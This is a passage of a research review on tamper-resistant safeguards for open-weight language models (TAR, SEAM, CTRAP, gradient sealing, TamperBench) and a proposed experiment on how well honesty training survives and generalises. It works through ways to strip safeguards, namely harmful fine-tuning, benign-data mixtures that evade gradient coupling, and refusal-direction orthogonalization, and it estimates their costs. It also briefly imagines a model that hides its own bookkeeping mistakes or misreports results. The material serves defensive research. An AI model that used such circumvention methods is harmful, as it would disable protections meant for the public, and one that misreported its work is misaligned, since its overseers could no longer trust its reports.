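The method has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the copy's loss on the harmful task stays high after those steps, while the loss on a desired task stays low. It also trains the attacker's output layer and step size to make the simulated attack as strong as possible.

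When a harmful task has only two possible answers, a model with the highest possible loss gets every answer wrong, so an attacker could recover the right answers by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore fitted the best simple correction to the model's outputs before computing the loss.

They tested the method on BERT-tiny, using short professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their". With the original pronouns, even a network with random weights could learn the gender task from ten examples with over 90% accuracy, so pre-training would have added little.

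The attacker tried 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 training steps each. Against the blocked model, the attacker did about as well as someone starting from random weights, even though the defence had simulated only 16 steps of an attack. A simpler defence, which removed gender information from the current features but never simulated an attack, made no visible difference.

So even in this small model, the features at release were a poor guide to what training could recover. However, the experiment covered only one pair of tasks, and Henderson and colleagues left larger models and other ways of fine-tuning to later work.

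### TAR: practising against the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the two loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses hazardous knowledge. It doesn't need to resist tampering yet.
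2. Pick a simulated attacker and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps on harmful data.
3. Compute a *tamper-resistance loss* on the attacked copy, which is low if the attack has failed.
4. Compute a *retain loss* on the unattacked model. This is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had after step 1.
5. Change the unattacked model's weights to reduce a weighted sum of both losses, discard the copy, and return to step 2.

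For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times and weighted the tamper-resistance loss three or four times as heavily as the retain loss.

Step 5 requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would affect the result of the attack. Doing this exactly would require differentiating through all 64 training steps. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a constant to the starting weights, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the starting weights. This is an approximation, because changing the starting weights would also change the path the attack takes.

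The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. An obvious choice is to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the right answer a probability of p. This loss has no upper limit (it is 1.39 when p = 0.25 and 9.2 when p = 0.0001), so a defender can score well by making the model very wrong for a moment. Even with a cap on the loss, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then quickly fell back.

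Tamirisa and colleagues therefore maximized *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four answers, entropy can't exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the value for random guessing. With this loss, TAR eventually resisted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions about weapons-related knowledge after the attacks. Guessing would score 25%. LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, was the best of the other defences.

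| Subject | No defence | LLMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

TAR worked far better for keeping knowledge suppressed than for preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and about 62–64% on the TAR model (the paper gives two slightly different figures).

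TAR's resistance also varied when the attacker trained small added matrices, as in LoRA, or used some step sizes that differed from those in the simulations. Independent evaluations, covered in the next section, led to a revised claim about TAR's strength.

Nothing in TAR's objective rewards making the attacked copy less capable. The retain loss applies only to the unattacked model, and the tamper-resistance loss applies only to harmful material. TAR may incidentally create some overlap between safety and capability, but its results can't show that this overlap causes the resistance to attack.

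### SEAM: turning the gradients against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built the overlap in directly. Their method, SEAM, starts from three sets of examples: harmful questions with harmful answers, the same questions with refusals, and harmless instructions with helpful answers. Write g_harm for the gradient of the loss on the harmful answers and g_ben for the gradient of the loss on the helpful ones. SEAM then trains the model on three losses at once:

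1. The *self-destructive loss* is the cosine between g_harm and g_ben. Training pushes it down towards −1, where the two gradients point in opposite directions.
2. The *unlearning loss* falls as the model gets worse at producing the harmful answers. This lengthens a later attack, which gives the coupling more steps in which to do damage. Wang and colleagues take a logarithm here to keep this term from wrecking the model.
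3. The *utility preservation loss* trains the model to produce the refusals. It contains no helpful answers, in spite of its name, but it steadies the model while the unlearning loss pulls at it.

The total is

L = L_unlearn + α L_preserve + β L_destruct

with α = 1 and β = 0.01 by default.

The earlier definition of weight-level entanglement used the gradient of a safety loss, which an attacker raises. SEAM uses the gradient of a harmful loss, which an attacker lowers, so a cosine near −1 in SEAM corresponds to a cosine near 1 under the earlier definition.

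Suppose g_harm has length 2, g_ben has length 3, their cosine is −0.8, and the attacker takes a step of size 0.01. The step moves the weights by −0.01 g_harm, which changes the benign loss by approximately

−0.01 × (g_harm · g_ben) = −0.01 × (2 × 3 × −0.8) = +0.048

The same step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, so the attacker gains less than the 0.048 by which the benign loss rises. If the benign loss is an average over words, that rise means the model gives each word of a good answer about 5% less probability, on average, than before.

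### Training on a cosine without the Hessian

To lower the cosine, SEAM requires information about how both gradients would change if the weights changed. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains this information, but for a model with seven billion weights it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute.

SEAM needs only the Hessian's effect along particular directions, however, and it can estimate this by computing the gradient at two nearby points. For example, the slope of x³ is 3 at x = 1 and 3.006003 at x = 1.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives 6.003, close to the true second derivative of 6.

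For the whole model, let c be the cosine, and let ĝ_harm and ĝ_ben be the two gradients scaled to length 1. The estimate is

∇c ≈ (1/ε) × [ (g_ben(θ + εd) − g_ben(θ)) / |g_ben| + (g_harm(θ + εe) − g_harm(θ)) / |g_harm| ]

with d = ĝ_harm − cĝ_ben and e = ĝ_ben − cĝ_harm.

The direction d is the harmful gradient with its component along the benign gradient removed, and e is the benign gradient with its component along the harmful gradient removed. The method therefore computes four gradients per step for this term and no second derivatives.

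Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. But if ε is too small, the two gradients are so similar that rounding errors outweigh the difference between them. They chose ε = 0.001. At 0.000001, and at 0.01 or more, the model either lost ability before any attack or self-destructed less strongly.

### SEAM under attack

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 4,000 examples in each of the three sets and 500 training steps. The standard attack fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. Wang and colleagues varied the attack's intensity by changing the *learning rate*, or step size.

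They scored harmfulness from 0 to 100 with a classifier. The zero-shot score is average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, taken without further training. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Learning rate of attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Zero-shot, undefended | Zero-shot, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
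| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model stayed safe and lost some of its ability after attacks at the two lowest learning rates, but its scores fell to roughly the level of guessing at the two highest. When asked about poisons, it still refused in fluent English after an attack at a learning rate of 0.00005, but produced a long string of commas and words like "the" and "to" after an attack at 0.0001.

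A third score, accuracy after fine-tuning on an ordinary task, is available only for models that had not been attacked. The SEAM model did about as well as the original on this score. It reached 94.4%, compared with 94.0% for the original, at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and 89.7%, compared with 90.0%, at sorting news articles.

The model collapsed even at a low learning rate. At 0.000001, its zero-shot score was still 39.2 after 12,500 steps but fell to 25.7 after 50,000. A collapsed model was also very hard to repair. Fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised its score from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. But an attacker who has kept the original file can start again with gentler settings.

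Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its zero-shot score exceeds 30. None of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B compromised the model, but Llama-3.1-8B reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with a zero-shot score of 35.5, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5 with 40.4. The weakest attack also succeeded in a test where SEAM trained on seven categories of harm and the attacker used seven others, with a harmfulness of 11.7 and a zero-shot score of 49.7. These failures are narrow, and the undefended models did much worse, but SEAM forces attackers to choose between harmfulness and capability less reliably than the main results suggest.

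### Which part of SEAM does the work?

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of SEAM with one loss removed. Without the self-destructive loss, attacks barely affected the zero-shot score, so that loss's cosine term causes the collapse. This is the best evidence so far that deliberate weight-level entanglement can make removing a safeguard damage a model's capabilities.

Changing β, the weight on that term, gives a more detailed picture:

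| Learning rate of attack | β | Harmfulness | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 3.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Under the weaker attack, harmfulness stayed low even with the cosine term almost switched off, so the unlearning and refusal training must have provided that protection. Coupling made the difference only under the stronger attack. SEAM thus combines a slowing design with a coupling design, and its low harmfulness under mild attacks is weak evidence of entanglement.

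To check whether the gradients oppose each other, Wang and colleagues plotted them for 100 harmful and 100 benign batches. In the SEAM model, the two groups of gradients pointed more than 90 degrees apart. But the plot shows only two dimensions and leaves out the direction of greatest variation, along which the groups differ even in the undefended model, so the plotted angle doesn't give the cosine between the full gradients. That cosine also depends on how the weights are scaled, as the query–key example showed.

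### Ways around a coupled gradient

The earlier network with a shared weight suggested that overlap stops only an attacker who leaves out ordinary examples. The same kind of calculation works for SEAM, although Wang and colleagues don't make it. Let the attacker minimize the harmful loss plus λ times the benign loss, with the same gradients as before. Their dot product is −4.8, so a step of size 0.01 changes the two losses by about

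benign: −0.01 × (9λ − 4.8)

harmful: −0.01 × (4 − 4.8λ)

The benign loss falls if λ is above 0.53, and the harmful loss falls if λ is below 0.83, so the attacker can reduce both with any value in between. At λ = 0.53, the harmful loss falls 36% as fast as it would without the benign examples, so the coupling slows this attacker by a factor of nearly three. This range narrows as the cosine approaches −1 and disappears only when the gradients are exactly opposite.

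Wang and colleagues tested mixtures on either side of this range. In one test they added the benign loss with λ up to 0.2. Harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4, just under their limit, and the zero-shot score rose slightly to 44.6. In another they hid harmful examples in a dataset that was at least four-fifths benign. Harmfulness reached 76.6 in the undefended model and 9.5 in the SEAM model, which kept its full zero-shot score. That fits the calculation, because with so much benign data the harmful loss should rise.

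The gradient lengths here are invented, and the real ones would change during training, so the calculation can't show which mixture, if any, would beat SEAM. But it is a reason to test mixtures in which harmful and benign data have similar weight.

An attacker can also remove refusal without using gradients. Refusal in many models depends on a single direction in the activations, and an attack called *weight orthogonalization* edits the weights so that the model can no longer write to that direction. It succeeded on 99% of harmful prompts with the original Llama-2-7B and on 98% with the SEAM version. Coupling the gradients gave almost no protection because the attack doesn't use them.

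Wang and colleagues reduced the figure to 36% by fine-tuning the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals meant to obscure the refusal direction. In this case, how refusal was stored in the features determined how easily an attacker could remove it. This is some evidence against the thesis that ease of removal depends on the weights.

### CTRAP: a prepared breakdown

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines collapse in advance as repeating one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the prompt. Its *collapse loss* is the average of −ln p(error) over every position in a set of ordinary conversations, so it is close to zero when the model predicts "error" everywhere.

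A model released in that state would be useless, so CTRAP applies the collapse loss one harmful step ahead:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α g_harm)

The alignment loss keeps the released model safe and helpful. To compute the second term, CTRAP takes a single imaginary step along the harmful gradient and asks how close the model has come to repeating "error". Both λ and α are 0.1 by default. For a small step,

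L_collapse(θ − α g_harm) ≈ L_collapse(θ) − α g_harm · g_collapse

where g_collapse is the gradient of the collapse loss. Since the alignment loss prevents the released model from collapsing, training has to increase the dot product, so that a step towards harm is also a step towards "error". SEAM sets harmful training against whatever improves benign answers, while CTRAP points it at one particular failure. Moving towards that failure damages benign answers too, but the size of the damage depends on how far the model goes.

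Yi and colleagues considered a company that fine-tunes its model on data its customers upload. A malicious customer controls only the data and can't change the step size or edit the weights, so CTRAP faced an easier test than SEAM did. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Gemma2-9B gave harmful responses 65.5% of the time with ordinary safety training and 11.3% with CTRAP. Averaged over three models and both pure and mixed harmful data, the rates were 25.1% and 4.0%.

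The trap is sensitive to α, the size of its simulated attack step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of responses were harmful at α = 0.1, compared with 12.2% at α = 0.01 and 10.5% at α = 1. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size imitates a real attack poorly.

The paper reports that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning and takes this as a sign that the trap has fired. By the paper's own definition, though, the collapse loss should fall when a model starts repeating "error". One of the paper's example responses does end in a long run of "error", so the trap fires at least sometimes, but the loss curves don't show how.

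### Sealing off a capability in advance

The newest of these methods, from September 2026, is meant to keep a model from learning something it doesn't yet know. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that a model can show no trace of a capability and still acquire it quickly. Its example is essentially the earlier network with output abx.

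Their method uses the *gates* in a language model's layers. A gate computes a smooth function of its input u, and the gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the function's slope at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. If a gate's input is strongly negative on forbidden material, training on that material hardly changes the gate's weights.

Li and colleagues choose which gates to seal by briefly training a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden material and selecting the gates whose inputs rise most. They then return to the original weights and add a *seal loss* to training, the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates, where u is a gate's input and τ is a negative threshold. This loss pushes each input down until it reaches τ. Two other losses suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

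Gradient sealing is designed to slow an attacker. It shrinks the attacker's gradient without tying it to anything useful. The seal is partial. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 23% on the attacker's data and by 11% on ordinary data.

In one test, the defender and the attacker each had ten questions about each of 20 invented authors the model had never encountered. The score, *extraction strength*, measures how readily a model reproduces the true answers. After five passes through the attacker's data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.4% with the seal and 16.3% without it, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 21.8% with it and 26.4% without. The largest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 92.9% with the seal and 90.9% without, so the seal gave it no protection.

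The defence did better when the defender had the attacker's exact questions, with the largest Qwen model scoring 45.1% after five passes. But among all the checkpoints that kept at least 90% of their usefulness, the best one for the attacker still scored 96.1%, so the defence mainly delayed the attack.

Li and colleagues also tested a model that already had hazardous knowledge. After an attack, its accuracy on biology questions was 65.4% with no defence, 34.8% with RMU (an older unlearning method) and 34.1% with sealing. On cyber questions, its accuracy was 31.1% with the best older method and 30.2% with sealing. Most of the benefit therefore came from suppressing the knowledge, and the seal added little.

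In the test with invented authors, Li and colleagues chose the attacker's learning rate using the undefended model and used the same rate against every defence. Someone attacking a model with small gradients would try larger steps, so these results may overstate the resistance.

### What ordinary users lose

These safeguards don't help if the released model is much worse than the original. The developers measured usefulness in different ways, so the rows below show each model before and after a defence, but can't be used to compare methods.

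| Safeguard | Model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | Llama-3-8B | General knowledge | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| TAR, chemical security | Llama-3-8B | General knowledge | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| TAR, cybersecurity | Llama-3-8B | General knowledge | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| TAR, refusal | Llama-3-8B | Conversation, out of 10 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Zero-shot tests | 51.6% | 50.8% |
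| SEAM | Llama-3.1-8B | Zero-shot tests | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Maths after fine-tuning | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| CTRAP | Qwen2-7B | Maths after fine-tuning | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| CTRAP | Gemma2-9B | Maths after fine-tuning | 50.7% | 53.8% |

TAR substantially reduces capability. Its biosecurity version lost 19% of the original score, nearly twice the relative loss that Hossain and colleagues allow a successful attacker on a similar test. SEAM barely reduced Llama-2-7B's capability, but the loss was much larger on the newer and more capable Llama-3.1-8B. CTRAP raised some scores and lowered others, with an average change close to zero.

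Li and colleagues adjusted every defence to keep at least 95% of the original usefulness, so sealing reduced usefulness by at most 5% on their measure. Sealed models also learned ordinary economics material about as well as undefended ones. Henderson and colleagues showed that their blocked model could still identify professions, but they had trained it on that task, so we can't infer from this result what happened to its other abilities.

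These safeguards also take the developer longer to train. The self-destructive loss roughly tripled SEAM's training time, and CTRAP took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training. The developer spends this extra time only once, because later fine-tuning runs at normal speed.

A legitimate user might also set off a collapse by accident. To check for this, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model didn't collapse, and the share of safe requests it refused in a separate test fell from 16% to 8%. But a company that trains a model to recognize harmful answers may need data much closer to an attacker's, and SEAM could then damage the company's model too.

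## What independent tests of these safeguards show

Most of the evidence for TAR, SEAM and CTRAP comes from the teams that built them, who have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for better attacks. If weight-level entanglement determines tamper resistance, safeguards that tie safety to capability should also outlast other safeguards under attacks by outsiders.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest outside test. Of their nine threats, two use harmless training data and represent accidents, six use harmful data, and one changes the model's internal representations but not its weights. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its ability. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how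 specific and convincing it is.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that damaged its safety most. In a smaller follow-up test, larger models were no safer. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.83 and the related 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence built in. Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by each defence's developers, so errors in recreating the defences can't explain the results. Only two of the five defences helped noticeably. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless material differently, lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after training on harmless data. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

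The other was TAR, which lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss on an easier test.

Some of TAR's improvement may come from the model being less capable, because StrongREJECT scores vague or unconvincing answers as less harmful. In the same study, Hossain and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama models scored as more harmful after an attack than the corresponding base models, although both refused about as often, apparently because the tuned models' harmful answers were better.

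The researchers also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, since most questions on that test have ten options. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Their version of TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

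SDD (Self-Degraded Defense) is the most relevant of the seven to the split thesis. Like SEAM and CTRAP, it is designed to make a model lose its general ability under malicious fine-tuning. Yet on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Because of the 10% limit, the attacked models had also kept most of their ability, so the intended degradation didn't stop these attacks. This is a poor result for collapse designs, but it covers only one implementation with its default settings, and SEAM and CTRAP were not among the seven.

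### Weaker attacks

Developers had designed several of these defences for weaker attackers, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into ordinary training data. Hossain and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They also tuned the defences' settings against this weaker attack.

Some defences worked under these conditions. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced how much the defences lowered the models' capabilities. After tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points instead of 14.

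When the full-strength attack returned, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case, with or without tuning.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to limit their claims to a narrow, well-defined set of attackers they have carefully tested against. After several case studies, they warned against relying too heavily on current safeguards designed to be durable.

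Tamirisa and colleagues have made their claim for TAR more modest. In the second version of their abstract, they wrote that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They changed this to hundreds of steps in the third version and kept that figure in the peer-reviewed paper. The lower figure fits the attacker they assume, who can fine-tune for up to about 500 steps.

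Casper and colleagues reach similar conclusions about the whole field in a paper first circulated in 2025. They report that ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning fail within dozens of steps, whereas outside testers have confirmed that the best defences last several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers who train a model against simulated attacks have so far simulated only a narrow class of attacks.

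The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, jointly published a more recent assessment, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026's verdict that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been hard to achieve robustly. They believe that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards, and that common tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They recommend treating any estimate of an open-weight model's remaining risk as more uncertain than the same estimate for a model behind a controlled service.

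Some defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks fail when attackers adapt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially even without retraining.

That last result is bad for security, but it doesn't count against the split thesis, because the attack involved no training. It does show that the number of training steps is a poor measure of safety when an attacker has an easier option.

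### One route and many routes

Coupling is a local property that determines what happens when someone starts at the released weights and moves in the direction that makes the model more harmful. Other directions from the same weights may lead to an equally harmful model without the damage. For example, SEAM made ordinary harmful fine-tuning destructive, but editing the refusal direction out of the weights worked about as well on the SEAM model as on the original.

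An attacker can choose the cheapest route. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the prices of the different routes from the released weights, and a is the price of getting a comparable model elsewhere, the attacker pays

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, a)

Coupled gradients raise p₁. If p₂ was already lower, P doesn't change at all.

A competent model without the safeguard usually exists already, because the developer started with one. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a safeguarded model is often a modified version of a model that lacks safeguards. This lets us bound Δ, the competence a model must lose when a disposition is removed. After one of the attacks, the undefended Llama-2-7B was highly harmful, yet it scored only 0.2 points lower on the zero-shot tests than the SEAM version did before any attack, so Δ is at most 0.2 points.

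For TAR, Δ is negative. An attacker who recovered the original model from the biosecurity version would gain 12.6 points of general knowledge as well as the hazardous biology. So neither safeguard has function-level entanglement in the strict sense, the only kind that could deny an attacker a competent harmful model altogether.

Tse and colleagues call filtering the pre-training data one of the most durable defences available, because they argue that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. An attacker can still teach the model that capability, however. If filtering does last longer than other defences, strict function-level entanglement can't be the reason, because a model trained on the unfiltered data would also be a competent function without the safeguard, so Δ is again close to zero.

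Some known ties at the level of function make competence depend on a dangerous skill, when a safe design would make it depend on the safeguard. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which draw on closely related skills. A developer who wants a model that can't attack computer systems may have to accept one that is worse at defending them.

### Is a high price enough?

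One reply to this argument is that a defender only has to make a harmful model too difficult to reach, not impossible. Every encrypted file has a password that opens it, but encryption still works because finding the password takes too much computation.

These safeguards are weaker than encryption because fine-tuning gives an attacker feedback. Someone fine-tuning a model can see after each step whether the loss has fallen, whereas someone who guesses a password almost correctly gets no sign that they were close. To be as strong as encryption, a safeguard would have to remove that feedback along every route an attacker could take. Tse and colleagues mention research on encrypting a model's parameters so that the model can be run or changed only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model.

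Still, the basic point is right, and the question becomes how much an attack would cost. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in the *Deep Ignorance* tests cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues allow their attacker would cost $10. Forty runs of that length, the number in TamperBench's search, would cost $400.

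Larger models cost more to train. If the price of a step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would cost about 145 times as much per step as the 6.9-billion-parameter model in those tests. A run of 500 steps would then cost about $1,450, and 40 runs about $58,000. That would deter most individuals but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. Larger models might also need more or fewer steps. The forum post's author knows of no rigorous study of this, and considers it crucial to whether safeguards on open weights can work at all.

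Attackers also need suitable training data and enough skill, so money may not be their only obstacle. Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is a bottleneck. Tse and colleagues are more pessimistic, because a small number of harmful examples can be enough. But they expect that mainly well-resourced groups will be able to tamper directly with the largest open models, because of the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune them.

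But only one group has to pay to remove the safeguards. As Tse and colleagues point out, that group can then publish the modified model for others to download. If 10,000 people use a version that cost $58,000 to make, the cost is less than $6 per person. To be effective, the price would therefore have to deter the most capable attacker willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring the average attacker.

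The price also has a ceiling, the term a in the formula above. An attacker won't spend $58,000 on a protected model if an unprotected one of similar ability is free. Tse and colleagues also argue that releasing a model adds little risk when its capabilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Even without a free alternative, an attacker who could afford nearly the cost of pre-training could train a new model without safeguards, which is why Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers. A safeguard that is expensive to remove therefore matters most for a model that is well ahead of other open models.

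A defence could thus work just by making the safeguard hard enough to remove, but no safeguard in these tests comes close to being hard enough for a determined attacker. A safeguard that takes little effort to remove may still be enough against accidents and careless customers, as Booster's result on Qwen3-8B suggests.

These results don't refute the claim that weight-level entanglement governs tamper resistance. A safeguard can double the number of steps needed to remove it by one route, as the claim predicts, and still provide no useful security. A coupled safeguard that failed to slow even ordinary fine-tuning would be evidence against the claim. SDD's result hints at such a failure, but Hossain and colleagues didn't report how strongly SDD had coupled the gradients, so the coupling may have been weak.

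### The half that these studies leave out

Another claim of the split thesis is that weight-level entanglement has little to do with how far values generalize. The safeguards provide no evidence for or against this, because none of their developers measured a model's values on new capabilities.

The developers measured harmful answers or forbidden knowledge, along with ordinary usefulness, and Hossain and colleagues measured much the same things. Their toolkit also tests mathematics, biology and coding, but these tests measure how well a model does the work, so a model can do well on all of them while misreporting its results to the user.

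The two TamperBench threats that use harmless data come closest to measuring extension. Researchers train a model on new material, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests. CRL's improvement from 0.35 to 0.26 is a result of this kind. The harmful requests are unrelated to the new material, so these tests show whether an old refusal survives further training. Extension would require the value to appear in the new work itself. For instance, a model that had just learned to manage a company's accounts might still refuse to discuss explosives but hide its own bookkeeping mistakes.

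Refusal is also a poor choice of disposition for this purpose because it applies only to certain requests, and most new skills give a model no reason to refuse. Honesty would be more informative because a model could misreport something when using almost any skill.

### Four models that would test the thesis

A direct test would vary coupling in the weights and sharing in the features separately, which requires four models: one with coupled weights, one with shared features, one with both and one with neither. It would measure how hard the safety training is to remove and how well the values generalize in each model. None of the studies above included such an experiment, but most of the parts for it exist.

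All four models would start from the same pre-trained weights and learn honesty from the same examples. The examples have to match because more varied ones could by themselves make honesty generalize further. Before the tests, the four models should be equally capable and equally honest on familiar tasks.

To control coupling in the weights, the researchers could use SEAM's cosine term. In two of the models, they would push the gradients for dishonest answers and ordinary competence towards opposite directions, and in the other two they would keep these gradients close to perpendicular. A penalty on changes in activations, like the one in TAR's retain loss, would help stop this training from altering the features.

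To vary how much honesty and careful work share features, the researchers could compute a persona vector for each and add a loss term that brings the two vectors together in two of the models and holds them apart in the other two. Since a direction can be present without affecting behaviour, they would also have to steer along the honesty vector and check that the model's behaviour changes.

Each model then needs two tests, on separate copies:

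1. **Removal.** Outside testers try to train the honesty out. The result, T, is the number of steps in the fastest attack that leaves the model within 10% of its original ability. They may mix in ordinary examples, choose the step size and rescale the weights, because a test without these options would favour coupling.
2. **Extension.** The researchers teach the model a new skill, such as running software experiments, with data that never raises a question of honesty. The result, V, is its honesty score when it reports on failed experiments, divided by its honesty score on familiar tasks. A value of 1 means that honesty has extended fully.

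Another version of the extension test would give the models a new tool without training them. If weights matter only when training changes them, coupling could affect V in the version with training but not in this one.

The model with neither coupling nor sharing is the baseline, and the views predict these changes from it:

| View | Coupled weights only | Shared features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
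| Split thesis | T rises, V stays the same | T stays the same, V rises | Both rise |
| Shape of the loss | T stays the same once the shape is matched | T stays the same once the shape is matched | T stays the same once the shape is matched |
| One structure, deep version | Little change | Both rise | Both rise |
| One structure, compact version | Little change | T falls, V rises | T falls, V rises |

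The second row makes no prediction about V because that view concerns only removal. "Matched" means the researchers adjust the four models until the loss is equally steep and curved along the attacker's path. Without that control, SEAM's cosine term might slow an attacker by making the loss harder to descend, and the researchers would mistake this effect of steepness for evidence of the split thesis. Perfect matching is probably impossible, but the researchers could measure the remaining differences and check whether they predict T better than the coupling does.

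In the deep version, resistance comes from skills that really depend on the value, so coupling the weights alone should change little. If the gradients merely oppose each other at release, an attacker should be able to get around them by including ordinary examples.

Suppose the baseline takes 100 steps to corrupt, the model with coupled weights 300, the model with shared features 100, and the model with both 300. Coupling then triples T whether or not the features are shared, as the split thesis predicts. If the model with both took 600 steps and the other three took 100 each, coupling would protect honesty only in combination with shared features. That result would fit none of the rows, and separate experiments on weights and features would have missed it.

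The hardest part may be building the two models, each with one kind of entanglement but not the other. A weight's gradient depends on the activation that feeds it, so making two features overlap will tend to make their gradients overlap too. If repeated attempts to separate the two kinds of entanglement failed, that would be some evidence that they share a single structure, though the methods could also have been too crude.

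Rescaling partly solves this problem because it changes the gradient cosine but leaves every feature and output unchanged. Researchers could make several rescaled copies of one honest model, each with a different degree of coupling, and run both tests on each copy. If V differed between copies, the weights would affect how far values generalize even when the features at release are identical.

The removal tests would need more than four models because relearning speeds vary from run to run. With five models of each kind (20 in total), 40 attacks per model and 500 steps per attack, the tests would take 400,000 steps and cost about $8,000 at two cents a step. Training the models and testing their honesty would cost extra.

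## Which level predicts how far trained values extend

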